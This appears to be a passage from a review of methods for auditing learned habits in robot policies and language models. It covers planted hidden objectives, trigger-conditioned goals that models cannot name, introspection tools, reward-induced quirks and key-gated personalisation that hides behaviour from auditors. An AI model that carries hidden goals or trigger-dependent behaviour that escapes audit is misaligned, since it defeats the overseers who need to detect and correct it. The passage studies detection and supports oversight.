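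Finding evidence was also easier than interpreting it. Summaries of test conversations directly described one model's rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for excessive agreement with the user and missed the planted behaviour. People have sometimes done better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a language model's hidden objective without knowing what they were looking for.

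### Asking the model

A language model can sometimes describe a habit that nobody described to it. Betley, Bao and colleagues (*Tell Me About Yourself*, ICLR 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in which the answer was always the riskier option. The examples avoided words such as "risk". When asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless" 97% of the time. A model trained on the cautious options always answered "cautious".

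The descriptions were less complete when a behaviour depended on a trigger. Some models pursued one goal when a user's message contained a certain code and a different goal when it contained another. They gave a 95% probability that their behaviour depended on some unusual feature of the message, compared with 75% for models trained on the same messages with no link between code and goal. But they could not identify which code went with which goal when asked directly. A trainer's habit could pose the same problem if it appears only in certain situations.

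In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. The AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool and 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool. For a model with 52 planted behaviours that all served one hidden goal, the tool revealed 16 of the behaviours but never the goal.

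Most of these studies use behaviours that researchers planted on purpose, whereas a trainer's quirk is usually an accident. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying accidental quirks in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for various purposes, measured how each had changed on safety tests, and trained the models to describe those changes. The training also helped with models and kinds of safety problem that it had not included. Such self-reports take little effort to obtain but need checking against behaviour, and the many robot policies that output only motor commands cannot produce them.

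### What tracing to a trainer will miss

If all the trainers share a habit, perhaps because the same supervisor taught them, removing trainers one at a time cannot expose it. Recruiting a trainer from another team is a better way to find such habits than analysing the existing data further.

If a robot does something odd in a situation that no demonstration covers, such as when a mug is lying on its side, the records can't show how often each trainer did the same thing. Other behaviour depends on the random seed, like the preferred direction in the T-block study, or on the network's design. Training with several seeds reveals which behaviour depends on the seed, and training a second type of network on the same demonstrations can reveal which depends on the design.

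Later reinforcement learning can add habits that no demonstrator had. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its language models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company traced the habit partly to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This training had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all the other modes combined.

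The personality label was a better clue to the source of the creature mentions than records of who wrote the training examples, which might have led an auditor to blame the writers. But switching off the personality would have left a third of the mentions, because the habit had spread beyond it. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it picked up the habit too.

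Some odd habits have less clear sources. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) examined whether human raters' preferences had taught language models to overuse certain words. Tests on Llama, a related model, were consistent with that explanation, but the raters in the experiment seemed to treat "delve" differently from the other overused words. An auditor therefore needs records of rewards and ratings as well as demonstrations.

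Finally, a style may appear only under one label or key. An auditor can try every label if there are only ten, but a secret key is much harder to find. At least one method for robots uses such keys to protect people's privacy.

### Trainers' privacy

Records that connect behaviour to a trainer also identify a worker. An employer could use them to rank people, cut someone's pay or blame one person for a robot's accident. Replacing names with codes gives limited protection. The chess and Counter-Strike studies identified people from their decisions, so anyone with a named recording of a trainer might be able to match it to that trainer's code.

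Simple precautions reduce the risk. Most audits need only the trainers' codes, since an auditor can exclude trainer 17's demonstrations and retrain the policy without knowing who trainer 17 is. An organisation can therefore store the list linking codes to names separately from the demonstrations, restrict access to the few people who need it, and set a date for deleting it. Trainers should know before they record that audits may trace behaviour to them. The organisation can also promise not to use audit results to assess their performance, which gives them less reason to hide their usual way of working.

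Protecting the records does not stop the policy itself from revealing habits. As Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, point out, anyone who can run a personalised policy can watch what it does. Their method, PRoP, hides a person's preferences behind a key, such as a password converted into a string of bits. A small network turns the key into a list of numbers δ, which rescales the signals z entering a layer of the policy:

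output = f(W diag(δ) z + b)

W and b are the layer's ordinary weights, and f is its usual non-linear function. Training rewards the personal behaviour when the key is correct and the standard behaviour when the key is missing or wrong, including when it is wrong by a single bit.

Twelve people tested PRoP by ordering sandwiches from a robot arm. The researchers trained PRoP and two alternative methods on each person's order, then ran each method with the correct key, a random key and a key one bit off. With the wrong keys, PRoP revealed people's orders significantly less often than one of the alternatives. It also had the best average score for making the right sandwich, but its advantage was not significant against both alternatives. In simulations, one network served about 16 people before performance began to decline.

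These tests show that PRoP makes preferences harder to discover, but they do not prove that a determined attacker would fail. Christie and colleagues designed PRoP to imitate some effects of encryption without the overhead. It also protects people who personalise a robot for their own use, whereas a worker's habits usually end up in a policy that the employer wants everyone to use.

PRoP also makes auditing harder. The simulations used keys of up to 128 bits, which allow about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so an auditor without the right key would see only the standard behaviour. If a personalised robot knocks mugs off shelves for one user, investigating the fault requires running the robot with that user's key. The user could enter the key during a supervised test, so that the auditor sees the behaviour without holding the key.
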